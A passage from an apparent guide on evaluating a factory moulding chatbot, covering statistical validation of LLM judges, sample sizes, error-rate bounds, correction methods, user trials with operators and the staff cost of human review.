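A plant can validate the automated judge for a stated use, as it does the chatbot. For the moulding assistant, that use might be checking after each software change whether answers name the right setting and direction. Experts would continue to rate severity.

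The developer should have the judge assess one criterion at a time and give it the gold answer and the relevant page of the manual. If the chatbot uses tools, the judge should also receive the record of which tools ran and what they returned. Ordinary software, rather than the judge, should do any checks it can, such as comparing a pressure with the machine's maximum.

A simple first test of the automated judge uses deliberate mistakes. Someone takes 50 correct answers and changes each in one important way, such as swapping "raise" and "lower", reversing two steps or deleting a warning. An expert confirms that the altered answers are wrong, and the judge then scores both versions unlabeled. If it often passes the altered ones, the plant can stop testing it and save the experts' time. The developer can also pad some correct answers with irrelevant detail to check that the judge doesn't give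 higher scores for length.

Deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so the judge also has to face the chatbot's own answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical method for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three experts score the same answers independently. The method leaves out one expert at a time and checks, for each answer, whether the judge or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. Ties count for both. The judge wins against the expert if the data show that

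judge's share > expert's share − ε

Each share is the proportion of answers on which that rater was at least as close to the others, and ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose the experts score 100 answers from the moulding assistant, and the method leaves out Engineer A. The judge and Engineer A are equally close to the other experts' scores on 80 answers, the judge is closer on 8, and Engineer A is closer on 12. The judge is therefore at least as close as Engineer A on 88% of the answers, and Engineer A is at least as close as the judge on 92%. The difference is −0.04, with a standard error of about 0.045.

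With an allowance of 0.2, which Calderon and colleagues suggest when the human raters are experts, the judge wins easily. The difference is 0.16 above the limit of −0.2, or about 3.6 standard errors. With an allowance of 0.05, the difference is only 0.01 above the limit, or about 0.2 standard errors. The judge may well be good enough, but the plant would need more than 100 answers to show it.

An allowance of 0.2 is generous for technical advice. In every 100 answers, the number on which the judge does worse than the expert can exceed the number on which it does better by 20. This may be acceptable for clarity, where an occasional mistake does little harm. A plant would want a much smaller allowance for whether an answer names the right setting, and it should choose the figure before seeing the results.

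Even a small allowance doesn't protect against rare dangers. If two of the 100 answers contain severe errors and the judge misses both, its share falls by at most two percentage points. The plant should therefore test the judge separately on a collection of severe errors, real and invented, and count every miss. Until the judge does well on that test, experts should read all the answers to hazardous questions.

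The result also applies only to the criterion, the judge and the kind of chatbot that the plant tested. A judge that is reliable on short shots may be poor on hydraulics. If the plant changes the chatbot's language model, the new model may make subtler errors than the one whose answers the experts scored. Replacing the judge's own model can also shift the scores, even if the chatbot stays the same, so it helps to record the judge's exact version, its instructions and the documents it received. NIST's AI 800-2, a guide first released as a draft in January 2026, covers planning, running and reporting automated benchmark tests more generally.

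After any such change, experts should score a new batch of answers alongside the judge. The batch should include some answers the judge passed, because reading only those it failed would not reveal the errors it missed.

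## How many answers experts must read

Singh and colleagues report that the best version of their safety chatbot correctly answered 86.66% of the questions about the robot, or 52 out of 60. With 60 other questions of the same kind, the score could easily have been several points higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 93%, calculated with a method whose ranges contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

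These limits come from the Wilson formula:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares many methods in simulations and recommends this one for pass rates from small samples.

The runner-up got 50 answers right, which gives a range of 72% to 91%. Since both versions answered the same questions, the fairest comparison uses only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. In the best case for the winner, there were only two such questions and it got both right. Two fair coin tosses match half the time, so this is no evidence that the winner is better.

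A plant should therefore decide whether its 95% pass mark applies to the observed score or to the lower end of the interval. A chatbot that gets 291 of 300 answers right scores 97%, but its interval starts at 94.4%, so it would pass if the mark applied to the observed score but narrowly fail if it applied to the lower end.

### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all questions similar enough to have been included in that set.

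The range of 76% to 93% applies to generalized accuracy. Singh and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero so that it would repeat the same answers. If it did, another run on the same 60 questions would again produce 52 correct answers. Its benchmark accuracy would then have no sampling error, but its accuracy on other questions about the robot would be as uncertain as before. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, says that two chatbots can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

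A plant usually wants to know about generalized accuracy, because operators will not ask the test questions word for word. This affects how it should spend its experts' time. Suppose the chatbot answers each of n questions k times. The variance of its average score is

(B + W/k) / n

B is the variation between questions, since some are harder than others, and W is the variation between repeated answers to the same question. Reading more answers to each question reduces only the error from W. In an invented example with B = 0.08 and W = 0.036, reading one answer to each of 60 questions gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Reading five answers to each lowers it to 3.8 points. If the experts instead read those 300 answers from 300 different questions, it drops to 2.0 points.

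Repeating hazardous questions is still useful. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models in which AI agents often succeeded at a task on one run and failed at it on another. A moulding assistant might likewise refuse a question about an open guard four times and answer it the fifth time. The comment also recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, along with the average.

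Keller and colleagues propose a more elaborate statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. It gave narrower intervals for 22 language models on three public tests, but it needs more assumptions than a simple average. A plant testing one chatbot on a few hundred questions would have much less data to check those assumptions.

### When the experts find no severe errors

Suppose experts read 100 answers and none contains a severe error. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share s of all answers are severe errors, the chance that n independent answers contain none is (1 − s)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

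(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives s ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, experts who find no severe errors in 100 answers can be 95% confident only that the severe error rate is below 3%. If they find none in 300, they can be equally confident that it is below 1%. If the moulding assistant gives 19,000 routine answers a year, a rate just under 1% could mean almost 190 severe errors. A pass mark of "no severe errors found" is therefore weak unless it also specifies how many answers the experts must read.

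The limit for hazardous questions in the earlier example was one failure in 500. Showing that a chatbot meets this limit takes about 1,500 questions if it never fails, or about 2,400 if it fails once. To have a good chance of passing, the chatbot must be much better than the limit. If its true failure rate is one in 1,000, half of what the plant allows, it has a 22% chance of answering 1,500 questions without a failure.

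If the chatbot refuses with a fixed message, ordinary software can identify the refusals, so experts need to read only the other replies. It is harder to write 1,500 questions that differ in substance. Thirty rewordings of each of 50 questions would reveal little about hazards beyond those 50.

The rule of three also assumes that the sample resembles real use. If a tenth of operators' questions are vague complaints and the sample contains none, finding no severe errors in the sample sets no limit on the rate of severe errors in answers to those complaints. The safest sample is a random draw from the logs of a supervised pilot. Questions from manuals can cover hazards missing from the logs, but the plant should report the results for the two sources separately.

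### Reading more of the dangerous answers

A random sample mostly contains questions on which a mistake would do little harm. Suppose 10% of the moulding assistant's permitted questions concern cleaning and mould changes, where bad advice could injure someone. A random sample of 300 questions would include about 30 of these. Even if experts found no severe errors in those 30 answers, the assistant's rate of severe errors on such questions could still be almost 10%.

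The plant can instead use stratified sampling, dividing the questions into groups and sampling more heavily where errors would be severe. If experts checked 150 questions from each group and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for cleaning and mould changes would be 2%. The overall score would then need reweighting, because cleaning and mould changes make up half the sample but only a tenth of real use.

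| Group | Share of real use | Answers read | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and mould changes | 10% | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Everything else | 90% | 150 | 6 | 4% |

Multiplying each group's share of real use by its error rate gives an estimated overall error rate of 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 4% = 4.6%. The estimated accuracy is 95.4%, which is above a 95% pass mark. Adding up the errors without this weighting gives 21 out of 300, or 93% accuracy, which wrongly puts the chatbot below the pass mark.

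The overall estimate is slightly less certain, with a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a random sample of 300 with the same error rates. That loss of precision is worth accepting if the plant cares most about preventing injuries. The weights should come from logs, because a wrong guess about how often operators ask each kind of question will bias the result.

### Correcting an automated judge's pass rate

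An automated judge can score thousands of answers, but its pass rate includes its own mistakes. Experts can measure these mistakes by scoring a sample that the judge has also scored. The two figures that matter are sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it fails.

The observed pass rate combines the correct answers that the judge passes with the wrong ones that it lets through:

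observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and credit it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease. (This is a different Lee from the one who led the moulding study.)

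If the judge passes 90% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60, the true share of correct answers is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%. Of 1,000 answers, about 862 are correct and 138 are wrong. The judge passes about 845 of the correct answers and 55 of the wrong ones, 900 in total.

A judge can also understate accuracy. This judge's score would be almost exactly right for a chatbot with 95% accuracy, because it would pass about as many wrong answers as it failed correct ones. For a more accurate chatbot, its score would be too low.

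The Miami figure of 86.66% is a judge's pass rate, because GPT-5 marked the 60 answers. With the error rates in the example, the true figure would be about 80%, but nobody measured GPT-5's error rates. The true figure could also be higher than 86.66%, because a judge can be too strict, as one was in the later Miami study.

The correction adds its own uncertainty. When the denominator is small, modest errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity cause large errors in the result. Specificity is hardest to estimate for a good chatbot, because it gives few wrong answers on which to test the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared the corrected estimate with one based on the experts' scores alone. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges gave a corrected estimate with less variance than human votes alone. On an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini gave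 a corrected estimate with less variance than the human scores alone.

Their formula implies that a judge of technical chatbots must be very accurate. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both to beat expert scores alone when half the chatbot's answers are correct, and about 96% when 95% are correct. These thresholds assume an unlimited supply of answers for the judge to score, and they would be higher with a limited supply.

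A plant that measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them for every chatbot can rank the chatbots wrongly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

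### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe another way to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions. When the predictions are a judge's scores, the estimate is

judge's pass rate on all answers + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the sample both scored

The second part estimates how far off the judge is. The method works whatever causes the judge's errors, as long as the experts' sample is random.

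In an invented example, the judge scores 2,000 answers from the moulding assistant and passes 90%. Experts score a random 200 of them.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts pass** | 172 | 3 | 175 |
| **Experts fail** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 182 | 18 | 200 |

On these 200 answers, the experts pass 87.5% and the judge passes 91%, so the judge's pass rate is 3.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting 3.5 points from the judge's 90% pass rate on all 2,000 answers gives an estimate of 86.5%.

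Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge contributes:

experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses the experts' scores alone. The best λ depends on how well the judge's scores predict the experts', and is about 0.78 in the example. The table uses the same judge throughout, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60, so the methods can be compared on the same data.

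| Method | Estimated accuracy | Approximate margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 1.3 |
| Experts' 200 scores alone | 87.5% | 4.6 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 86% | 5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 86.5% | 3.6 |
| PPI++ | 86.7% | 3.5 |

The pass rate from the judge alone has the smallest margin of error, but that margin ignores the judge's bias. Correcting this rate for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate than using the experts' scores alone. Prediction-powered inference is more precise than either of these estimates, because it also uses the pass rate in the experts' random sample.

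### When the judge saves expert time

Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert scores a corrected result is worth:

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of answers the experts score, N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. In the example, ρ² is 0.45, so the 200 expert scores give as much information as about 338 would without the judge. This saves the plant's two experts from each reading another 138 answers, which would take them more than 18 hours in total at four minutes per answer.

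Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each expert score as informative as about one and a half scores without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge is not worth using. In the moulding study, the judge's highest correlation with the experts was 0.35, a ρ² of only 0.12. Even if the judge had scored unlimited answers, it would have helped only as much as having about 14% more expert scores.

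The saving also shrinks as the chatbot improves. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60, ρ² falls from about 0.45 when 86% of the chatbot's answers are correct to 0.22 when 98% are.

Very small expert samples are risky. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic state that their method always improves on intervals from labelled data alone, but *No Free Lunch* (2025) questions this because the method estimates the weight from the same small sample. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert scores for each chatbot version, with an absolute minimum of 15. The developer must also not use the expert-scored answers when working on the judge's instructions, or the judge will do better on them than on other answers and the correction will be too small.

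A correction based on old expert scores can also be wrong once the assistant changes. Suppose the plant improves the moulding assistant to a true accuracy of 95%. The judge's pass rate would now be about right, but subtracting the old 3.5 points would give about 92%, and the new version would fail. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity would avoid this mistake, as long as the judge's error rates stayed the same.

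A judge's scores may still need correction even when they agree closely with experts' scores. Arawjo constructed an example in which new instructions make a chatbot's feedback shorter and better by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, so its scores show no improvement, even though their agreement with human scores is 0.83, where 1 is perfect. After correction with 15 human scores for each version, the estimated gain is 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The data are artificial, but a plant could easily face the same problem if it instructed its chatbot to give shorter answers.

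All of these methods still need large samples when severe errors are rare. If the 200 answers that experts read contain no severe errors, they don't show how often the judge misses one. The corrected estimate may then look precise only because the sample had no severe errors for the judge to miss.

### What the reading costs

If two experts each read 300 answers and spend four minutes on each, they need 300 × 2 × 4 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours in total. The table below shows what experts would establish with different amounts of reading.

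| Different answers read | Hours for two experts in total | 95% interval if 97% are correct | Upper limit if none is a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 91.5–99.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 40 | 94.4–98.4% | 1% |
| 500 | 67 | 95.1–98.2% | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 200 | 96.0–97.8% | 0.2% |

Four minutes is an assumption, so the plant should time its own experts during practice. Singh and colleagues instructed their chatbot to answer in one or two sentences where possible, which an expert could check fairly quickly against a known page. A troubleshooting answer that draws on seven pages of a manual would take longer to check. Training, discussing disagreements and writing the gold answers all take additional time.

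Developers use automated judges to choose between many versions of a chatbot because expert scoring takes so long. The Miami team's 24 configurations produced 1,440 answers to the robot questions, and two experts would have needed 192 hours to score them all.

Published evaluations divide their experts' effort very differently. The hours below are again calculated at four minutes per reading, because they are only meant for comparing workloads.

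| Evaluation | Different answers | Experts per answer | Total readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, robot safety | 20 | 11 | 220 | 15 |
| Blood vessel disease and surgery | 110 | 2 | 220 | 15 |
| MYCIN, meningitis | 100 | 8 | 800 | 53 |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 252 | 5 | 1,260 | 84 |

The robot and blood vessel evaluations took the same number of readings, but the blood vessel evaluation covered more than five times as many answers. Even the largest total, the kidney study's 252 answers, provides limited evidence about any one system because it was split evenly among six chatbots, with 42 answers each. Three of ChatGPT's 42 answers were potentially unsafe, a rate of 7% with an interval of about 3% to 19%.

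With a fixed number of hours, a plant also has to choose between having two experts read each answer and having more answers read. Suppose each expert notices 80% of severe errors. Two experts who miss errors independently would together catch 96%, so if they found no severe errors in 300 answers, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be 3 / (300 × 0.96), or about 1.0%. If they instead divided 600 answers between them in the same 40 hours and found no severe errors, the limit would be 3 / (600 × 0.80), or about 0.6%.

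Having one expert read each answer is therefore better for this purpose if the 80% figure is right, which the plant can check by inserting answers with known errors. But an expert who doesn't know about a hazard will miss it every time. A sensible compromise is for one expert to read most answers and two to read those about cleaning and mould changes.

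## Testing with the people who will use the chatbot

Operators may make bad decisions with a chatbot even if experts approved every answer it gave in a test. An operator has to notice which facts matter, type them in, understand the reply, choose between its suggestions and act on one. A test set skips these steps, because someone has already written the question and an expert reads the answer.

Suppose parts start coming out incomplete an hour after a change of resin, but the operator types only "parts not full". The chatbot suggests more pressure, which is a reasonable answer to that question but may not be right for the machine. Lee and colleagues observed that IM-Chat gave poorer answers to vague questions, and they suggest adding question templates or a module that asks the operator to clarify. IM-Chat already asks for missing details when it needs temperature and humidity readings for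 its numerical tool. But it can search the troubleshooting table without knowing the resin, so the resin change may never come up.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), a large randomised trial, shows that people can make poor decisions even with the help of a good model. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

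Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

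The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. In a further test, GPT-4o simulated the patient in 100 conversations with each model.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

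People using the models chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, and all four groups together chose correctly 43% of the time. But the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of people using the models, which would put the control group's success rate at 48% at most.

The fall from 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions were not penalized, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because each answer was a single option, and on that measure the gap between models and users was roughly 12 percentage points or more.

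The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their rate when they had the full scenario. Under 34.5% of participants' final responses included one, so participants must have dropped it in nearly half or more of the conversations where a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 39% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad.

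Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how the model could reply. One participant trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Two people gave GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a dangerous bleed around the brain, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which may have changed the answer, though the paper treats the difference as inconsistency in the model. An operator describing a fault could just as easily leave out that it began after a change of resin.

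Tests without real users did not reveal these problems. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their results only weakly predicted in which scenarios real people would struggle to choose a level of care, and did not predict in which they would struggle to name conditions. A plant might still use simulated operators to find software faults in long conversations, but they are a poor substitute for real operators.

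### How far this applies to trained operators

The percentages from the medical trial should not carry over to a moulding plant, where operators know their machines, can look at the gauge, and can often change a setting and inspect the next part. The trial's participants were imagining symptoms from a written description, and they used general-purpose models from 2024 without a set of approved documents. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

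The types of failure are more likely to carry over, especially to temporary workers who don't know which facts matter. Training helps but may not be enough. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians using a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Two studies with factory staff

The detergent factory's chatbot, described in *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, was an early case of testing with factory staff. Four managers and five operators tried four tasks:

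- ask how to solve a production problem or carry out a procedure
- write a report on a recent problem
- have the system check the report's logic
- upload new documents

They commented after each task and then answered open questions about benefits, risks and barriers.

Participants liked having information to hand and found the system quick, but one said questions had to be very specific to get a reliable answer. Another worried about wasting time on problems missing from the system's records. One operator found it "faster and easier" to ask an expert colleague nearby. But on the night shift a single operator runs each line, so there may be no colleague to ask.

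The study gathered opinions and did not measure whether anyone solved a problem faster or correctly. The company considered a trial on the running line too risky, so the participants never used the chatbot under production pressure. The models are several generations old, but the comments about specific questions and helpful colleagues could still apply.

*Evaluation of User Experience with RAG-based Chatbots for Searching Documentation* (Vještica, Akik et al., 2025) describes a longer trial at KEBA Industrial Automation, a medium-sized manufacturer where four of the seven authors work. Over at least two weeks, 18 people asked a chatbot more than 600 real questions. The chatbot searched product documents, standards, meeting notes and software specifications. Eight of the participants were software engineers and two were service engineers. The rest were managers, researchers, students and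 a tester, so the trial gives little evidence about machine operators.

Human evaluators checked the chatbot's answers to 32 questions. It answered 26 correctly (81%, 95% interval 65% to 91%) when it searched the technical documents for all products, and 29 (91%, 95% interval 76% to 97%) when it searched only those for the right product. With so few questions, the improvement could be due to chance, but it is plausible because choosing a product from a menu supplies a fact that people may forget to type. The moulding assistant could ask for the press and resin in the same way. Someone who picks the wrong product would get answers from the wrong manual, so a user trial should also record these choices.

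Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, and 16 of the 18 gave the importance of wording questions precisely a 4 or 5. Vještica and colleagues found that some questions were ambiguous and users had to revise them, even though these users were technical staff working with their own company's documents.

### Measured and remembered time

Neither factory study timed the work. Industrial trials that measure repair time, errors or scrap are hard to find, but there are some figures on how long aircraft maintenance technicians spend searching manuals.

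In *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, Jo (2025) tested a search system with ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline. Its language model ranks tasks from the manual and writes no instructions, because technicians must work from the certified text. Each technician received ten official task titles, reworded them in English and in Korean, and checked whether the right task appeared among the top ten results.

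Of 197 searches, 179 (91%) succeeded, with an average time of 18 seconds. The success rate was 96% in English but 86% in Korean, partly because some aviation terms have no standard Korean equivalent. The manual was in English, as manuals might be in many plants with workers from several countries.

Jo reports a 95% reduction in search time for experienced technicians, from 6.35 minutes to 18 seconds. Only the 18 seconds was timed, while the 6.35 minutes is the technicians' own estimate of how long a search normally takes them. The claimed 98% reduction for juniors is based on the same technicians' memories of how long searches took early in their careers, not on a junior comparison group.

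The average also leaves out the time technicians would spend after a failed search. If they then took the usual 6.35 minutes to find the task by hand, the average would rise from 18 to about 53 seconds. That would still be a large saving, if the estimate is right. A bigger limitation is that the technicians knew the title of the task they were looking for. A technician fixing a faulty brake has to work out which task is needed, and could open a plausible but wrong one.

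Maintworld's trade report *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes* gives a more dramatic figure, but it comes from the supplier, webAI, and has not been independently verified. The figure concerns one engine change at an unnamed European operation and covers only the search for instructions, not the time to replace the engine.

### What satisfaction scores can hide

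At KEBA, 16 of the 18 participants rated their overall satisfaction 4 or 5, and 15 rated the time the chatbot saved them 4 or 5. Only ten rated its accuracy 4, and nobody rated it 5. Participants said they expected more than 90% of answers to be correct, but most were satisfied with the chatbot, which got between 81% and 91% right on the sample.

Satisfaction was closely related to the time people thought they had saved. But both ratings came from the same questionnaire, so someone who liked the chatbot may have marked everything highly. People also often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, so they can't judge its accuracy well.

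In the medical trial, people who had used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, but more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes. They couldn't tell that they had done worse, because people using a chatbot don't ordinarily see how they would have done without it.

Users and experts can also prefer different systems. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three specialists scored six models on questions about a rare disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. Gemini-3.1-pro scored highest for accuracy and safety. Ten patients then tried the best three models and were most satisfied with Qwen-3.5-plus, whose answers in the expert test had been about twice as long as Gemini's. The patients may have had good reasons, since the specialists had rated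 Qwen best for completeness and humanity. Clinicians checked every answer before a patient saw it, a protection that operators at a press would not have.

Safe behaviour can even lower satisfaction scores. An operator who asks how to silence a gate sensor and is told to call the supervisor may give the chatbot the lowest rating. Satisfaction scores are still worth collecting, because operators won't use a chatbot they dislike, but should be paired with a measure of what people decided.

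### Running a trial at the plant

To make the tasks realistic, the organisers should give operators a situation and let them write their own questions. They might provide a tray of incomplete parts, the press settings and the last page of the shift log. Calling the defect a "short shot" in the instructions would provide a search term that a new operator might not know. Test questions copied from the manual have the same problem. Bean and colleagues included irrelevant details in their scenarios so that participants had to decide what mattered. They also ran three small pilots and rewrote their instructions as a result.

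In some tasks, the right decision should be to stop and call the supervisor. The trial should take place on a simulator or an idle press because some of the chatbot's answers will be deliberately wrong.

The participants should include new and temporary staff as well as experienced setters, with separate results for each group. Setters can solve many of the problems without help and will probably notice more bad advice, so a trial with setters alone would make the chatbot look safer than it is. Other tests cannot replace a trial with novices. *An NSF FMRG Supported Exploratory Study of Prompting Large Language Models* (Karimi Kenari, Bhumireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a manufacturing tutor that adapts its answers to four levels, from child to expert. The team compared embeddings of the questions and answers, and one researcher checked the answers against textbooks and papers. These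 checks showed that the answers differed between levels, but not whether a learner would understand them.

The plant also needs a comparison group that does the same tasks with only the manual, to tell whether operators succeeded because of the chatbot. If day-shift operators can normally ask a colleague, another group should be able to do so too, because the chatbot may help only at night.

Organisers should choose at random who gets the chatbot, since volunteers may be unusually skilled or keen. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how Alibaba did this with 5,940 new customer service agents. For four weeks nobody had the AI assistant, and for the next four only a randomly chosen group did. Few plants have that many operators, so each operator can instead do half the tasks with the chatbot and half with the manual. If the organisers swap the halves for every second operator, the hard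 tasks won't all be done with the chatbot or all with the manual.

Testers can plant wrong answers to measure reliance, meaning how far operators follow the chatbot when it is right and when it is wrong. The best wrong answers to plant are mistakes the chatbot has really made, because invented ones may be too obvious. In a hypothetical test, 20 operators each do 12 tasks, six with the manual and six with the chatbot, and the chatbot gives a planted wrong answer in two of its six tasks.

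| What the operator had | Attempts | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 120 | 90 (75%) |
| Chatbot with a correct answer | 80 | 74 (92.5%) |
| Chatbot with a planted wrong answer | 40 | 14 (35%) |

Adding up the two chatbot rows gives 88 right decisions out of 120, or 73%, so the chatbot seems slightly worse than the manual. But a third of its answers were wrong by design. If a share e of its answers are wrong in real use, the expected rate of right decisions is

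(1 − e) × 92.5% + e × 35%

With 5% wrong answers, the result is about 90%, well above the manual's 75%. The chatbot would lose its advantage only if about 30% of its answers were wrong. This average doesn't measure injuries, so the plant should count dangerous actions separately, including any by operators using the manual.

The last row also gives a rough first estimate of the catch rate, which until now the plant had to assume was zero. Even if all 40 attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 22% to 50%, and attempts by the same operator are not independent. Operators who see a wrong answer every third time may also become suspicious and check more than they would at work, so the rate at work could be lower. Using fewer planted answers would make the trial more realistic but would require more operators. The organisers should tell everyone afterwards which answers were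 wrong, so that nobody takes bad advice back to the press.

At ten minutes per task, this trial would take 40 hours of operators' time, the same as two experts need to read 300 answers. The plant should write down beforehand what it will measure and what result would stop the release. The main measure could be the share of correct decisions, followed by dangerous actions, time per task and whether the operator opened the source page. When the chatbot fails and the operator turns to the manual, that time should also count, up to a fixed limit, because timing only the successes makes a system look faster than it is.

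The written plan should also cover unfinished tasks and software failures. Bean and colleagues registered their design and analysis before the trial. When a technical fault left some participants without replies, the researchers replaced 98 people, changed their rule for when to stop recruiting, and reported both departures from the plan.

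## Whether reviewers catch wrong answers in use

A plant's own trial gives only a rough estimate of the share of wrong answers its reviewers catch, so results from elsewhere are useful. In published experiments, people corrected from about 20% to 97% of the machine's wrong answers. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and the highest figures come from a task in which reviewers could check the machine's answer just by looking.

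### Four forms of review

An approver can read each answer before the operator sees it. At a plant, an approver in an office would know more than most operators but couldn't see the press. The plant would also need a time limit for approvals. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a limit for a related form of supervision at the telehealth company Alan Health. A general practitioner must rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation.

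Operators can also check the answer themselves against the page it cites. They don't have to wait for anyone, but they may not know enough to spot a wrong answer.

For dangerous steps, such as purging hot resin, the plant can require a second person to confirm the answer before anyone acts on it. This adds protection only if the second person really checks the answer, and they may not if they know a colleague has already read it.

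Finally, the chatbot can pass the question to an expert. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

The table compares how much time these arrangements take for the moulding assistant. As in the earlier examples, operators ask 20,000 questions a year, the chatbot must refuse 1,000 of them, and a tenth of the other 19,000 concern cleaning and mould changes. The minutes per question are guesses.

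| Form of review | Questions a year | Staff minutes each | Hours a year | Delay for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | 19,000 | 4 | 1,267 | Up to 15 minutes, with a limit like Mo's |
| Operator checks the source | 19,000 | 1 | 317 | About a minute |
| Second person for dangerous steps | 1,900 | 10 | 317 | Until a colleague is free |
| Hand-over to an expert | 1,000 | 15 | 250 | Minutes by day, perhaps until morning on the night shift |

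Approving every answer would take most of a full-time job, and the plant would need someone qualified on every shift. If operators waited the full 15 minutes for each answer, they would wait a total of 4,750 hours a year. Approval before sending is therefore practical only for a small share of questions, or where the operator can keep working while waiting.

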